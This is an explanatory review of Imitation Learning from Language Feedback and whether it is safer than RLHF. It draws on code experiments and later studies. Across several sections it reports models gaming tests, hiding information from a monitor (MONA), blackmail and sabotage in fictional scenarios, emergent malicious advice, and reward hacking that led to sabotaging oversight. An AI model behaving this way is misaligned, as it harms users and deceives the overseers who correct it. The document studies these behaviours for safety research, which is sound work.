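The researchers first checked whether the untrained model could use the comments. Given one example of a repair in its prompt, it produced at least one correct program in ten attempts for 13.8% of tasks. When they replaced the comments with ones about other programs, the rate fell to 4.0%. The relevant comments helped, but the model was still poor at using them.

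The researchers therefore trained a separate copy as the refinement model, using 44 human repairs. This model produced a correct refinement within 30 attempts for 78 of another 128 tasks, and the researchers trained the final model on those 78 programs. The table shows the final model's results on 100 test tasks. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that one program passes all its tests, and pass@10 is the estimated chance that at least one of ten does.

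| Training data for CodeGen-Mono | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference programs | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT feedback and refinements, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT feedback and refinements, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points over the model before finetuning. The abstract of the journal version describes an improvement from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score after finetuning on reference programs, which had lowered pass@1. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference programs were less like the model's usual output and so harder to learn from. The explanation for why ILF matched human summaries is similar.

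ILF's three-point lead over human repairs is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and with 100 test tasks the standard error of a 36% pass rate could be as high as 4.8 points. The comparison also limited the human repairs to the 78 tasks that the refinement model had solved. Annotators had repaired the programs for all 128, so a developer with those repairs could have trained on 50 more examples. However, ILF may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the training settings for every other method but gave ILF the settings chosen for the reference programs.

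ILF's own result also depended partly on human repairs, which were used to train the refinement model. In an appendix to the journal version, Chen and colleagues replaced that model with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each given two examples in its prompt. Pass@1 was 34% with GPT-3.5 and 32% with GPT-4, so ILF could work without a specially trained refinement model. But these models may have been able to solve many of the beginner tasks without the comments, in which case CodeGen-Mono was partly learning from a stronger model. Testing GPT-4 without human comments would have helped to separate this effect from that of the comments.

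Unit tests create a similar problem. CodeGen-Mono had solved about two-thirds of the MBPP tasks at least once in 30 attempts, and the researchers could have finetuned it on those correct programs, using the tests but no human feedback. They didn't include this baseline, so the study doesn't show how much human feedback adds when a developer already has reliable tests.

### Replacing people with a model

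The code study also tested whether a model could write the feedback. Chen and colleagues had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, write both comments and refinements, then finetuned CodeGen-Mono on the refinements that passed the tests. As the table shows, the resulting models scored no better on pass@1 than the original CodeGen-Mono. Using up to 200 tasks brought modest improvements, but the models still scored below those trained with ILF.

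Chen and colleagues emphasize that ILF used only 122 human comments, 44 to train the refinement model and 78 that led to the final training examples. This leaves out the comments on the 50 tasks that the refinement model failed to solve, so people had to write 172 in all. At an average of $23 for a comment and repair together, these cost about $4,000, although for 128 of the tasks ILF needed only the comment, not the repair.

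The human comments were more useful than InstructGPT's. In samples of 50 from each source, the human comments addressed an average of 1.8 bugs, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. About 14% of InstructGPT's comments wrongly indicated that a program needed no correction, and 8% were unrelated to the problem. But the CodeGen refinement model succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs, so Chen and colleagues suggest giving it one correction at a time.

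InstructGPT often produced a correct program even when its own comment was wrong, so the comment can't have been what fixed the program in those cases. The experiment replaced the human critic and the refinement model at the same time, so the lower scores don't measure the value of human comments alone. Chen and colleagues expected the difference between human and model feedback to shrink as language models improved.

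## Whether ILF is safer than RLHF and could replace it

The experiments on summaries and code measured the quality of ILF's outputs, not their safety. The safety case comes from the forum post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, where the ILF team argues for three possible advantages: comments are less ambiguous than comparisons, ILF supervises a process as well as its result, and it yields a predictive model. The team concedes that ILF can't yet replace RLHF.

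### What a model learns from a comment

The first argument is that people can explain in a comment why they preferred one output, which a comparison can leave unclear. For example, they can say whether they liked that the agent ran right or that it reached the goal. This assumes that people give their real reason and that the model learns it in training.

The second assumption is doubtful, because ILF drops the comment before finetuning. If the goal is on the right in every training task, every improved attempt also moves right, and the final model can still learn to move right rather than to reach the goal. The tasks have to vary enough to separate these two rules, as they do when training on comparisons.

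A commenter pointed out that the post had confused goal misspecification, where the feedback itself favors the wrong behavior, with goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is right but the model learns a different goal that fits the training examples equally well. The team agreed and corrected the post. The running agent is a case of misgeneralization, so language feedback helps only if its content affects what the final model learns.

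*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, suggests that reasons matter more when they stay in the training text. In its fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Finetuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. ILF would normally leave such reasons out of the text the model learns to write.

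#### Experiments comparing text feedback with scores

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect faster learning from comments. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each. A learner told only whether the finished solution is correct may have to search through about S^L possibilities. If a critic points out the first wrong step, the learner can correct one step at a time, in roughly S × L attempts. For ten steps with four options each, that is about 40 attempts instead of about a million. The calculation assumes that the critic always finds the error.

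They then trained models on 4,000 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o writing step-by-step critiques. In one comparison method, which closely resembles ILF, the model rewrote its solutions using the critiques, and the researchers finetuned it on the correct rewrites. Another was reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their own method adds the rewrites to reinforcement learning.

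*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* includes a similar comparison on programming problems, without a stronger model as critic. The feedback consists of error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct solution that the model itself had found. The new method, SDPO, computes how likely the model would have been to write each token of its attempt had it seen the feedback, and trains the model toward those probabilities. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

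| Model and tasks | Before training | Finetuning on refinements | Reinforcement learning on scores | New method with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and science (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.0 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics and science (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.2 | 59.5 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |

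The new methods scored higher than reinforcement learning in all three rows. Finetuning on refinements did worse than reinforcement learning in mathematics and slightly better in programming. In the programming study, it also caused slightly more forgetting. The average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 41.4, compared with 41.8 for reinforcement learning and 42.4 for SDPO. Text feedback therefore seems useful, but ILF is no longer the most effective way to use it.

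Zhang and colleagues also finetuned each model on its own correct first attempts, a baseline missing from the ILF code study. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.3 and Qwen3-8B scored 54.8, so training on refinements was better by 0.9 and 4.6 points.

The comments account for only part of the new methods' gains. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, a randomly chosen rewrite raised the average score by only 0.6 points. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving more weight to the parts of the rewrites to which the model had assigned low probability. A version whose critique said only that the solution was incorrect scored 44.6, so the detailed critiques added about 2.5 points. In SDPO, the model's own correct solutions mattered at least as much as the error messages. In a shorter training run, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with correct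 solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

In an experiment closer to the running agent, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles (*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*). With reinforcement learning on scores, the model came to answer that no path existed, whatever the grid, and its accuracy reached 38.5%. That answer earns a reward whenever a grid has no path, and the score alone contains no information about why it is wrong on other grids. Accuracy reached 83.0% with training on answers rewritten after a critique, and 90.5% with training the model to predict the critiques.

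However, the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner. In the example Song and colleagues print, the critique lists the entire correct route, so the learner received the answer as well as an explanation. On logic puzzles and mathematics, their rewriting method did worse when they replaced the critique with only "correct" or "incorrect". Their ILF-style baseline, which finetunes on correct rewrites, also did worse than the full method.

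Training models to predict critiques has worked, which suggests that ILF may lose something by discarding the comment, but other results are mixed. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models to write critiques improved on ordinary finetuning by 4–10% on six mathematics benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-8B, the model scored 54.2, lower than with ordinary finetuning (56.3) or finetuning on refinements (59.5).

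These experiments measure whether answers are correct. They don't test a trained model where the intended goal and a similar wrong one require different actions, so they support the safety argument only indirectly.

### Whether ILF supervises the process

Process-based feedback addresses the steps that lead to a result. The ILF team points out that people could comment on each step of a model's reasoning, coding or research. They also call ILF itself process-based, because the refinements determine what each training update teaches the model.

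Giving a model a target to imitate doesn't by itself make training process-based. If it did, ordinary finetuning on human-written summaries would qualify too. Process-based training supervises the reasoning that leads to an answer, as a teacher does when marking every line of a proof. In the ILF studies, annotators commented on finished summaries and programs, and the refinements served as corrected answers. These gave the model something to copy but didn't check how it reached later answers.

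The team worries that RLHF trains a model to maximize reward by any means. The model might learn to flatter users or, in an extreme case, hack a data center to set its own reward very high. But ILF also uses a score to choose refinements, and a commenter on the forum post asked whether optimizing hard for the refinement that "best incorporates the feedback" would produce nonsense, as optimizing hard for reward does in RLHF.

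The ILF experiments can't answer this, because choosing the best of five summaries optimizes the score only weakly. Repeated rounds would optimize it more strongly. If finetuning perfectly reproduced the selected outputs, the score stayed fixed, and the comments themselves changed nothing, two rounds of choosing the best of five would be equivalent to choosing the best of 25, and three rounds to choosing the best of 125. In practice, people also comment on the new outputs in every round, so they could notice that a model had begun to exploit the score, an opportunity that a fixed reward model doesn't provide.

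#### Evidence from approval of individual steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether approving individual steps prevents gaming. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what it makes possible later, but MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be.

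In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. Under MONA, writing easy tests brought the model no later benefit. Its training reward was lower but its programs were better, even though both methods used the same ratings.

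In another experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, but MONA didn't. The model learned to hide it again when approval for a summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. Approval prevents this kind of gaming only if the overseer judges the step itself, not its results.

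MONA is a form of reinforcement learning that protects against gaming by limiting what each step is rewarded for, not by replacing reward with imitation. It doesn't stop exploits that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Writing a summary or a short program in answer to a prompt is a single step, so MONA's results aren't evidence that ILF prevented gaming in those tasks. ILF might gain similar protection on longer tasks if people commented on each step and selected refinements before seeing the final result. Selecting refinements by unit tests, as in the code study, would make the selection depend on the final result.

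### Whether a predictive model is safer

The ILF team contrasts supervised finetuning, which keeps training a model to predict text, with RLHF, which trains it to earn reward. They say ILF would benefit if finetuning is safer, but they don't claim to know that it is.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction might be safer because a pure predictor has no incentive to change the world to make later text easier to predict. It chooses each output because that output is the best prediction available. They also expect accurate prediction to be an easier goal to instill than most, because it is simple. But they distinguish finetuning from RLHF less sharply than the ILF team does. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way of steering a predictor, although they are unsure how well this describes RLHF models.

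Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model may predict what another AI would write. As AI-written text spreads online, a model may infer that the text it is continuing was probably written by an AI. If it predicts that the author is a malicious AI, it will produce what that AI would write. The ILF researchers concede that their method inherits this risk, which is especially relevant because models write the refinements. They suggest asking for refinements that look human and selecting those that look most human. This might not be enough because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, a prompt can specify only what a model would observe, not the facts behind it. A good predictor could respond to a request for human-looking text by predicting an AI that imitates a person.

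Kutasov and colleagues found something similar, though less extreme. They attribute much of Claude's blackmail to a gap in its safety training. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and less often after training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a larger set of these stories, together with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

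#### Harm from imitation and from reward

Imitation can also cause harm directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each covering one subject such as health, law or car maintenance. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, a term from earlier work by Betley and colleagues on insecure code. Training on correct answers did not cause it.

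Reinforcement learning produced the same effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Under reinforcement learning, models with earlier safety training became less misaligned than models without it, while under finetuning the earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. However, finetuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

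Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This matters for ILF because InstructRM can pass a refinement that follows the comment but adds an error elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk by reading a sample of the refinements before training. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, where an exploit may appear only after training has started.

However, reading the refinements may not reveal everything a model will learn from them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from training text that shows no obvious sign of them. This could happen in ILF because one model learns from text written by another, but the ILF studies didn't test for it. Anthropic researchers cite work by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which changing the prompts used in training prevented subliminal learning.

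Reinforcement learning has its own problems, as the MONA experiments show. Wang and colleagues report that models which exploited flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although they didn't become broadly misaligned. But imitation can also affect how often a model exploits its reward, as Anthropic researchers found when they finetuned a model on synthetic documents.

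Direct comparisons of the two methods for safety training don't favor finetuning either. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that finetuning's safety gains in reasoning models varied widely between datasets and often came with weaker reasoning, while reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better. Kutasov and colleagues used finetuning for most of their experiments because it was faster, but saw similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. These results suggest that the content of the examples or rewards matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

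### Whether ILF could replace RLHF

Even if ILF were safer, it would have the practical disadvantage that each new output needs its own comment. In RLHF, a reward model trained on enough human comparisons can score any number of new outputs. The ILF team therefore concedes that their method isn't a drop-in replacement for RLHF. They hope ILF will eventually need less human feedback overall, but acknowledge that their papers don't show this.

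Reusing a reward model also repeats its errors. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected finetuning transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training than when they selected them by asking a language model whether Claude had resisted the temptation. They believe the preference model's scores were a poor measure of appropriate behavior in those scenarios.

#### Critiques written by models

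As a remedy, the team proposes having models write the comments. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is the main example. In its first phase, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic then finetunes the model on the revisions. People write the principles once, and the model applies them to as many answers as needed. This solves the problem of reuse, but a general principle can't help the model find a fault that neither the model nor the principle's authors would recognize. Anthropic also used this phase before reinforcement learning, not in place of it, and had a model make the comparisons in the second phase.

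In 2023 the ILF team was unsure whether model-written feedback would be good enough, and their own test with InstructGPT had gone badly. A commenter on the forum post thought the best models could already perform every step, which would make finetuning cheap and almost unlimited. The commenter wondered why GPT-4 still produced harmful or false answers that it could probably recognize as such. They suggested that OpenAI might not have pushed the process far enough, or that the improvements might not extend beyond the kinds of prompts used in training.

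Later results are more encouraging about feedback quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it learned from its own critiques and 68.3 with the main method. But most of the problems had checkable answers, and it is easier to criticize a wrong calculation than questionable advice.

#### Current use at Anthropic

Anthropic still uses critique, revision and finetuning, but without a human comment on each output. Kutasov and colleagues describe a dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts an answer, reviews the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, and rewrites the answer to better fit the constitution. Finetuning on the rewritten answers reduced the misalignment rate in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios from 22% to about 1%. Without the final rewrite, the rate fell only to 19%.

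This is strong evidence that training on revised answers can improve safety, and the test scenarios were quite different from the training conversations. It doesn't show that such training is enough on its own. Anthropic combines it with training on documents about the constitution and with reinforcement learning. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents and finetuning persisted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve. Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training", and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it.

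Model-written critiques also don't solve scalable oversight, as the ILF team acknowledges. If people can't tell whether an output is good, they can't reliably write a useful comment on it or judge a comment written by a model. The team suggests that AI assistants could help people find faults, and that a better scoring model could predict how people with such help would judge each refinement. Both suggestions depend on the assistants pointing out the faults that matter, including those in the work of similar models.
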